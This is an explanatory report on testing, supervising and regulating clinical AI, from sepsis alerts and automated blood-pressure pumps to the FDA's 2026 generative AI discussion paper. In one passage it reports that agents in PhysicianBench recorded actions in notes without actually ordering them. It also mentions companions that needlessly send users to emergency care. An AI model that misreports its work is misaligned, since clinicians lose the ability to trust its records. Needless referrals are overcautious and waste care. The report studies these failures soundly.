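Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees promise in AI sepsis warnings that combine a slowly rising heart rate with a nurse's notes and the patient's history. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he says he worries most that companies build tools without involving nurses, so a new tool may add to nurses' work without solving their problem. He wants hospitals to involve both a specialist in nursing software and a nurse who does the relevant job,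 such as emergency triage.

The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. With a pump that changes its rate every few seconds, nurses can only decide whether it runs automatically and within what limits.

### Hospitals' reasons and the time saved

Hospitals adopt these tools largely because their staff are overworked. In the 2025 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), 31% of employees reported burnout from work (ICT&health, *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI*, 2026). Nurses are also choosing to use AI. The share who use it every day has doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks (Twenter, *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, 2026).

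The clearest time savings are in paperwork. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, led a trial of software that listens to consultations and writes notes, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine NHS sites. HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) reports that appointments became 8.2% shorter and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. Mercy Health, an American hospital group, cut the time nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83%, according to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*.

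Cutting a short task by a large percentage may still save little time. If an end-of-shift note takes 12 minutes, an 83% cut saves ten minutes, enough to check five alerts at two minutes each. A hospital that introduces note-writing software and room monitoring together could easily leave its nurses with more work than before.

None of these figures concern systems that act. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, found 13 reports that met its definition of agentic AI. Only two of them tested nurses and AI working together in live care. The reports did not establish that such systems reduce nurses' total workload once oversight time is included. The reviewers stress that this gap in the evidence does not show the systems to be ineffective.

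### Designs that make supervision workable

The most effective step is to reduce how much people have to supervise. A hospital can let a system take small, reversible actions within fixed limits and require approval for the rest. For example, a pump might change the norepinephrine dose by up to 20% in ten minutes on its own but need a nurse's approval for a larger change. These requests would be rare, so the nurse would be more likely to think about each one. A request for a larger increase would also alert the nurse that the patient's need for the drug is rising fast, which may be a sign of bleeding.

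Software can also filter alerts before they reach anyone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* proposes a second model that hides predictions likely to be wrong. The researchers tested it only with simulated clinicians. Such a filter could also hide a correct warning.

An alert should show its evidence in a form that staff can check quickly. A nurse can compare "Heart rate 87, 92, 107, 125 over six hours", Goettl's example, with the monitor in a few seconds, but "High risk of sepsis" gives them nothing to verify. Chanda and colleagues' results are a reason to show the measurements, with their times and sources, instead of a persuasive explanation. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

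Staff also need to practise taking over. A surgeon who takes control from a robot has to deal with instruments already inside the patient, and an ICU nurse who takes over a pump has to choose a rate within seconds. Drills can include a false sensor reading or a frozen screen, so that staff practise noticing faults as well as taking over. Working without the system now and then may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish endoscopists regularly worked on days when the software was off, but their detection rate on those days still fell. Hospitals should therefore measure how well staff perform without the system.

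Every shift needs a named person who can switch the system off without asking permission. Susan spent a week looking for someone with that power over a work schedule, and a patient on a faulty pump can't wait that long. The hospital also has to plan for what happens after that. If one nurse is covering 20 rooms because software monitors them, she can't watch them all without it, and she will hesitate to switch it off unless extra staff are on call.

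### Great Ormond Street Hospital's agent programme

In November 2026, Great Ormond Street Hospital announced a programme to test AI agents across the hospital. Robinson (2026), in *AWS, GOSH & Hyland Partner on Agentic AI Hospital Initiative*, reports that the programme has NHS funding and runs for 15 months, until October 2027. The software company Hyland is building the platform with the hospital, and Amazon Web Services provides computing credits and technical guidance. Hyland's software will oversee and audit what the agents do. The hospital is also working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

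The agents will start with administration. ICT&health reports that one of the first two applications will check suppliers' statements against invoices for discrepancies. Staff will keep doing the work by hand while the agents run alongside, so the hospital can compare the two before it considers wider use.

This order is sensible because an accountant can correct a mismatched invoice the next day. Running both processes also lets the hospital count the agents' errors without relying on a supervisor to notice them. It requires extra work at first, though, since staff have to do the task manually and compare the results.

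Success with invoices would be little evidence that nurses could supervise agents on a ward. An invoice can wait until someone has time to look at it, and everything needed to check it is on paper. Staff read an audit log after an agent has acted, so if an agent ordered drugs, they would also need a way to stop it before the order reached the patient. Hyland's chief executive, Jitesh Ghai, already calls the programme a blueprint for using agents safely in hospitals, though his company sells the platform and the programme has almost a year left to run. The hospital could make its results much more useful to others by publishing both the agents' accuracy and the staff hours spent checking their work.

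## Testing before use and monitoring after

Great Ormond Street Hospital plans to run agents alongside staff who do the same work by hand. This is close to a silent trial, in which a system processes live cases but staff cannot see its output. Silent trials come partway through a longer series of tests.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Whether a system makes obviously bad predictions or choices | What would have happened to the same patients under different treatment |
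| Simulation | How the system copes with thousands of faults and emergencies | Anything the simulator's designers left out |
| Silent trial | Whether the system works on this hospital's current patients and equipment | How staff would respond, or how patients would react to its actions |
| Use with approval | Whether staff understand its proposals and correct the bad ones | How it would perform without those corrections |
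| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better with it than without it | Rare harms, and results in very different hospitals |
| Wider release | Rare failures, and changes over time | Whether the system caused them, unless some patients go without it |

Researchers working on learned insulin doses and on the robot that removed rabbits' appendixes drew wrong conclusions from past data, and tests in simulators exposed both problems. Simulators also let developers test how a controller handles bleeding and failed sensors without endangering anyone. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* (2026) describes a test module for controllers that balance fluids against blood pressure drugs.

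*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes the next stage for a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages and the side of the obstructed kidney differed from the earlier data, and the images arrived in a new format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further groups of silent-trial patients. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of such local evidence a major gap. According to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), there is no formal guidance yet on how to run silent trials.

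A silent trial is less informative for a closed loop. If a silent controller would raise the norepinephrine rate to 0.12 but the nurse leaves it at 0.10, the next pressure reading reflects the nurse's dose, so the trial cannot show whether the controller would have overshot. The trial can still reveal bad readings, lost data and dangerous proposals. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) adds that developers should document stress tests with difficult inputs before letting a system influence care.

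When staff approve each action, patients receive the combined decisions of the system and the people correcting it. If 3% of the system's proposals are dangerous and nurses reject them, patients may do well, but a hospital that then drops the approval step will be using a system it has never tested without those corrections. Approval also changes the timing of treatment. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, note that waiting for a clinician's confirmation can bring back the delays that automation was meant to remove.

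### More proof for faster and less reversible actions

Few systems need every stage in full. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and how irreversible an action is. Four of the ladder's six rungs come before any test on new patients:

- define the decision in a way that makes clinical sense;
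- check whether past records can support the comparison at all;
- estimate the policy's benefit, using several methods;
- look for plausible conditions under which that estimate fails.

Prospective studies come next, and monitoring after launch comes last. A later stage does not make up for a missing earlier one. For example, a well-run trial of a sedation policy would still be a poor guide if the policy's reward left out survival.

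A home system that sends exercise reminders can move through testing quickly. Its developers can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomly decides, many times for each person, whether to send a reminder. A useless reminder does little harm, and the developers soon learn which ones work. Varying a drug dose so freely would be unethical, so a learned dosing policy needs simulation, a silent trial and closely supervised use before a randomised trial. A robot that cuts tissue needs even more testing, because a surgeon who sees its mistake may be unable to undo it.

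Zhao also wants researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached, so that readers do not mistake a simulation for a clinical result. The ladder is a reasoned but untested proposal from one researcher's narrative review. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given action, which is partly a statistical question.

### How little a few successes prove

If a system fails with probability q and its cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which that chance drops to 5%:

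q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The robot SRT-H clipped and cut tubes in eight pig gallbladders without a failure, but with a sample that small, its true failure rate could be as high as about 31%. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still complete eight cases in a row without a failure about one time in 20. The rabbit robot completed three of four operations, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

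| Cases in a row without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a system is tested on n cases and none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n, as long as n is more than about 30. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the developer needs about 4,700 cases in total.

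Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if future cases resemble the test cases. Three thousand cuts on ten gallbladders provide much less evidence than one cut on each of 3,000 gallbladders. Changing the software also weakens the evidence from all earlier cases.

The safety evidence for a device that runs continuously depends on the hours of use as well as the number of patients. The 20 patients on automatic control in Lyon spent about 40 hours on it in total. Even if no dangerous fault occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one fault every 13 hours.

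Showing that a system improves outcomes also requires many patients. If 10% of patients have a serious complication and a new system reduces that to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because such trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends first using past data and silent trials to choose the version most likely to help.

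No developer will run 3,000 flawless operations before release. Developers therefore need reasons beyond test results to expect that failures will be rare, or that someone will catch them before they do harm.

### A safety case for the blood pressure pump

A safety case sets out those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the automatic norepinephrine pump, a hospital might start by claiming that, in its cardiac ICU, the pump can hold the mean pressure of adults with an arterial catheter between 65 and 75 mm Hg for up to two hours after surgery, with a nurse close by, at no greater risk than manual control.

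Felippe and colleagues group failures of such systems into problems with the sensor, the algorithm, and the connections between devices. The hospital also has to consider the patient and the staff.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure reading is wrong | Signal checks, comparison with an arm cuff, and a limit on how fast the dose can rise | Move the sensor and damp the signal on a bench model |
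| The reading stops | Hold a recent average dose and call the nurse | Unplug the monitor and time the alarm |
| The controller crashes or loses contact with the pump | The pump expects a regular signal and enters its own fallback state if the signal stops | Crash the software and cut the cable |
| Delays make the dose swing up and down | Cautious gains, and a minimum time between changes | Simulate longer delays than the hospital has measured |
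| A steady pressure hides bleeding | An alarm on the dose, and a nurse's approval for large increases | Run drills with a simulated bleed |
| Nobody responds to an alarm | A named nurse and a named backup | Measure response times on night shifts |

The connections between the controller, pump and sensors deserve as much attention as the algorithm. Felippe and colleagues found two studies that reported communication failures between the controller and the pump. The pump needs a built-in fallback, because a crashed controller cannot send it instructions. Some sensors also lose readings often. An early system that relied on an arm cuff had to be interrupted in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the measurements.

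There is good evidence that the pump controls pressure, but not that it prevents major complications. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled five trials with 176 patients and found that automatic control increased the time on target by 34 percentage points and reduced the time with low pressure by 18 points. The risk ratio for major complications was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44, so the pump could prevent most of them or more than triple them. Only 106 patients in all six trials had automatic control, most of them for a few hours. Even if the controller had seriously harmed none of them, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 2.8%.

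A hospital could use this evidence to justify a closely supervised trial, but not to justify leaving the pump running overnight with one nurse covering several patients. Writing the case down makes this limit in the evidence hard to overlook.

The claim should lapse, and the pump should return to manual control until someone has reviewed the case, if any of the following happens:

- the hospital changes the monitor, the pump or the software on either;
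- the delay between a pressure reading and the new dose exceeds the longest delay in the tests;
- doctors want to use the pump for longer, on other kinds of patients or with another target;
- a nurse has to cover more patients than in the tests;
- staff take over from the pump much more often than before;
- a patient comes to serious harm and nobody can rule out the pump as a cause.

The condition about targets matters because the right blood pressure varies from patient to patient. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single target now seems inappropriate for patients with sepsis. A pump that keeps blood pressure at exactly 65 mm Hg could therefore still harm a patient who needs 75.

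### Finding hazards, and the risk of paperwork

Engineers have several established ways to find hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a system part by part and work out how each could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harm, such as an overdose, and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, they identify when each control action would be dangerous. This last method suits closed loops well because it covers hazards that can arise while the sensor, controller and pump all work as designed, such as an overdose caused by lowering the bed.

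Learned systems need additional assurance because nobody wrote their rules. Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method that links each hazard to a requirement for the learned component, and then to evidence that the component meets it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the learned policy for sepsis, and retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each of four hazardous choices.

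The penalty reduced the policy's hazardous recommendations by only about 6%, from 20,079 to 18,929 across 984,269 decision points. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices at the same points. Zhao argues that developers should not express strict clinical exclusions only as penalties, because a policy can still recommend an excluded action if a reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. A fixed rule that blocked the four hazardous choices would remove all of them, but it would also block some reasonable decisions. Doctors gave little or no treatment at more than half of the points where mean pressure was below 55 mm Hg, and Festor and colleagues suggest the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

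The main objection to safety cases is that they can become paperwork. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed dangers that a careful analysis should have found. A hospital that buys a pump first and writes the case afterwards has the same incentive to assume the pump is safe. Festor and colleagues warn against treating safety assurance as a "post hoc bolt-on activity".

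To keep a safety case from becoming a formality, it helps to have someone outside the project try to refute it, and to include results from tests that could have gone badly. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an NHS evaluation in which the hospital first ran the software silently and used the findings to prepare its safety case. Stating the conditions under which a case lapses also helps, but only if someone checks those conditions after release.

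### What changes after release

A system that passes every test can still get worse. Patients change, as they did during the pandemic, and so do laboratory tests, scanners and clinical practice. These changes are all forms of distribution shift. If doctors begin to treat sepsis earlier, for instance, a blood pressure of 90 no longer carries the risk it did in the training data.

There is little research on how to detect such changes in practice. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met their criteria. Only some of those studies monitored a system in live use. Overall accuracy was an unreliable warning sign. In one study, the data shifted in clinically important ways without an obvious fall in overall performance. In another, a model still ranked patients well while its predicted risks became less accurate.

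The software may also change. A language-model agent often runs on a company's servers, and the company can replace the model without changing its name. The hospital's test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. An update can also change the agent's behaviour without changing its average score. If the old and new versions each answer 180 of 200 test cases correctly, the new one could be wrong on 20 cases that the old one got right, and staff will not expect those errors.

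An update meant to improve a system can make it worse. Felippe and colleagues describe DIVA, a system that gave blood pressure drugs to women having caesareans. Its developers made an advanced version that also responded to how fast the pressure was changing. The typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the new version overreacted to noise in the finger sensor. Hospitals should therefore insist that the version they use stays unchanged, rerun their own tests before accepting a new one, and keep the old one as a fallback.

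An effective system biases its own outcome data by preventing some of the outcomes it predicts. Retraining on those records can be harmful, because the new model may learn that patients with alarming results are safe and stop raising alerts for them. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

### Two checks a hospital can use

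A control chart can track a measure that the system's success distorts less, such as how often staff take over. Suppose an ICU has 200 pump sessions a month and nurses take over in 4% of them, or about 8 a month. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, and the usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 16. If a month has 17 or more takeovers, the hospital should look for a cause, such as a new batch of sensors. The chart detects changes, so it will miss a fault that was present from the start. It will also miss a problem that nurses have stopped noticing.

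A random holdout measures accuracy more directly. The hospital hides a small, randomly chosen share of alerts and records what happens to those patients under ordinary care. Because staff never see these alerts, the alerts cannot affect the outcomes. Suppose a sepsis system raises 10,000 alerts a year and the hospital hides 500. If 30% of the hidden alerts turn out to be correct, the true rate for all alerts is probably between 26% and 34%.

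If seeing an alert reduces a patient's risk of death from 10% to 9%, a holdout that hides 500 alerts a year will cause about five deaths a year. It would also be too small to prove the benefit, which would take about 7,400 hidden alerts, or roughly 15 years and 74 deaths.

A holdout is therefore easiest to justify at the beginning, when nobody knows whether the alerts help, and harder to defend as evidence of benefit grows. A hospital can limit how long patients go without alerts by running the holdout for only a few months, or by introducing the system ward by ward in random order, as the SCREEN trial did.

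### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices on the US market with the FDA's list of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the specialty and the year of clearance.

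About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had a later recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjustment for this and other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Clinical testing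 probably prevents some recalls, but the unadjusted threefold difference overstates how many.

For the 43 recalled devices, users and manufacturers most often reported problems with how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Testing the algorithm alone would miss many of these problems.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them, so a small company's lack of recalls could mean that faults in its devices went undetected.

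### Injury reports

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examines the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the system's first three years or so, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In 2021 Acclarent, which says it distributed the system but did not design or make it, announced the addition of machine learning. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

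At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

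Reports alone cannot establish that the AI caused the rise. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using such reports to estimate how often harm occurs, compare devices or track changes over time. The database does not record how many operations took place without a problem. The TruDi reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would barely have changed. Publicity or a lawsuit can also prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

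The counts can also be too low because some problems go unreported. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, so if a nurse stops a faulty pump in time, the database may have no record of it. A few reports about an algorithm are also easy to overlook, since the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have had nothing to do with AI, or the person reporting may have had no way to tell whether AI was involved.

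The reports are still a good reason to investigate. To find out whether the new software made TruDi less accurate, an investigator would need the number of operations done with each version, a record of whether the AI features were switched on, and logs of both the instrument's true position and the position shown on the screen. Manufacturers could build such logging into a device before releasing it.

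## Regulation and responsibility for harm

The power to make manufacturers build in such logs, or test a system before selling it, depends first on whether the law treats the system as a medical device. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. A language model that drafts letters to insurers is not a device, but the same model becomes part of one if a company sells it to set insulin doses.

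The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices counted in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reached the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A 510(k) notification seldom requires a trial showing that the device improves patient outcomes.

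In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to her;
- it lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

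The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, because the clinician has no time to review its reasoning. For example, a sepsis alarm is a device, but a program that lists guideline antibiotics for a doctor to consider usually is not. Software that advises patients or relatives does not qualify for the exemption.

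Enforcement has been looser than the guidance suggests. Hospitals had used sepsis scores built into their record systems for years before the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis, in April 2024. The fourth condition offers less protection than it seems to, because a visible source can make a wrong answer more convincing, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

### Planned updates and closed loops

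A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A predetermined change control plan removes this step for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. The plan describes each change, the tests the new version must pass, and the risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis model might retrain it every year and release the new version only if it detects sepsis in at least 80% of septic patients in a test set without raising more false alarms. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so, as Covington notes.

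In guidance issued in September 2023, the FDA advised makers of closed-loop devices to show how the controller copes with faulty sensors and differences between patients, and what fallback state it enters. It also advised them to consider how automation affects staff, who may lose track of what the controller is doing. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 sets out how to develop such a controller, from defining the variable it controls to analysing faults and validating the finished system.

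Both documents suit a controller with a known formula better than a policy learned from hospital records. They also concern controlling a measurement, so a norepinephrine pump could satisfy both without evidence that it prevents deaths or kidney injury.

The FDA also plans guidance on AI and surgical robots. It would be most useful if it based the evidence it requires on what a robot can irreversibly damage and how quickly a surgeon can stop the robot.

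### The discussion paper of August 2026

None of these rules was written for software that can give a different answer each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses on the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later, so formal rules for generative AI may also be years away.

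The paper grades each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels as non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A device that scores high on both would need the most evidence.

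The table places four kinds of system on the axes. The placements are illustrations, not FDA decisions. Most sepsis alerts and drug pumps contain no generative AI, so the paper would not cover them.

| System | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Non-directive if it shows a score; directs action if it tells staff to start treatment | Severe |
| Order-writing agent | Supervised if a clinician signs each order; autonomous if the order takes effect at once | Limited to severe, depending on the order |
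| Automatic norepinephrine pump | Supervised if a nurse is watching; autonomous if nobody is | Severe |
| Home companion | Non-directive when it chats; directs action when it advises whether to seek care | Limited for a rash, severe for chest pain |

The order-writing agent shows why the FDA wants the second axis. In the paper's comparison, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a suspected stroke, even if both act with equal independence.

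The first axis does not distinguish enough levels of supervision for closed-loop systems. "Supervised" covers both a doctor who signs every order and a nurse who glances at a pump between patients. The pump in the Lyon trial changed its rate without anyone's approval, so it had far more autonomy than an agent whose orders wait for a signature, but both would be classified as supervised.

The FDA addresses some ways of disguising how directive a product is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. A home companion might start by explaining what insulin does and, ten questions later, tell someone to take four more units. The FDA is therefore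 considering whether to judge the whole conversation instead of single replies. It would also count needless referrals as errors, along with missed emergencies, since a companion that sends everyone to an emergency department wastes care and eventually loses its users' trust.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that the FDA's paper gives no consistent way to place a device on them. It fears that a small difference in wording could move a product into a category with much heavier duties, so companies would design products to avoid that category rather than to reduce risk. The criticism is fair, and worked examples would help.

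The Chamber also argues that the FDA should judge a product's risk by whether someone qualified checks its output before it affects care, and should not presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. Most home companions would still rank high in risk by that standard, because nobody checks what they tell a user at night.

### Examining a device like a doctor

A device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs to test them all. The FDA notes that doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet either, and it proposes evaluating devices in a similar way, first with something like a board examination and then through something like supervised practice. The FDA would assess the finished product as patients or staff will use it, not the language model inside it.

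*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists ten elements of the examination. Three cover safety, including recognising an emergency and resisting attempts to push the device outside its purpose. Four cover clinical skill, including doses that depend on weight or kidney function. Two test whether answers hold up when someone rephrases the question or speaks with an accent. The last applies to agents, which should notice when a tool fails and stop for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

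For the second stage, the FDA describes five kinds of evidence, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- a silent trial;
- conversations with actors who play patients;
- clinicians' review of its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Another language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model.

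The comparison with doctors has limits. A licensing examination tests a sample of a candidate's knowledge, and licensing relies on years of observed training for the rest. A candidate who passes can usually be trusted to know whether she has placed an order, but the agents in PhysicianBench sometimes wrote an action in the note without ordering it. An examination for agents would need to check what they do in the record system as well as what they write. The element for agents could cover this if the FDA defines it strictly.

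The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that new names may confuse more than they clarify. She also finds no discussion of how a maker should specify what a generative device must do, although any pass mark must come from that specification.

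The pass mark is unsettled. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes the paper's two candidates, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is lower, and it doesn't account for the same error being repeated wherever a device is used. If 1,000 doctors each misjudge 5% of their patients, they mostly make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. If all 1,000 use a device that is also wrong 5% of the time, patients of the same kind get the same wrong answer everywhere, and a colleague who consults the same device won't notice. A device used that widely should probably have to beat the median clinician.

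### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the examination periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Its clients would benefit from the change, but its point about the limits of a study before launch is sound, especially for software that changes every few months.

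The exchange works less well when errors are serious and hard to see. Suppose a device passes 300 test cases without a dangerous error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, so if 10,000 patients use it every month, as many as 100 could receive a dangerous answer in the first month. At that rate, clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 100 cases would have a 37% chance of finding no dangerous answers. Such monitoring is reasonable for a device that explains test results, but it is a poor substitute for trials of a device that starts drug infusions.

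Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before, for other devices, and in her firm's experience has been reluctant to make them.

### Models that belong to someone else

Many device makers will build on a language model that another company trained and can change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, such as their training data sources, known failures and a commitment to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its device is safe.

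This would help reviewers more than hospitals, which could not see the file. It also depends on developers' goodwill, and the FDA acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose. Unannounced updates are a more urgent problem. Planned change agreements handle them badly, because a device maker cannot describe in advance a change that another company has not yet designed.

The FDA also asks how to assess agents, whose errors can accumulate over many steps. Agents that control another device or take clinically significant action could count as devices, while those that coordinate care, write notes or contact patients may not. These other agents can still cause serious harm, for instance if one closes a task after a missed dose because a relative replied "OK". A hospital or care service would have to test them itself, because no regulator would require the testing.

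### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Hospitals and doctors mostly want manufacturers to take responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups consider manufacturers best equipped to evaluate these tools. The American Hospital Association had already asked for risk-based standards on how vendors measure their devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). Manufacturers resist prescriptive rules. Their trade group, AdvaMed, told the FDA in response to an earlier request that duplicative monitoring requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

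Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can monitor a clinical AI agent's performance alone. The manufacturer can compare results across hundreds of hospitals, but only the hospital knows about recent changes on its wards, such as new blood pressure monitors or a nurse covering three more beds. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals can afford to do their own checks, but small independent ones probably can't.

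Patient advocates also worry about products that the FDA doesn't regulate at all. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on wellness products lets some products that are not medical devices suggest that a user contact a health professional. The AHA asked the FDA to clarify or withdraw that part of the guidance. If such a product doesn't make that suggestion, users can assume they don't need a doctor.

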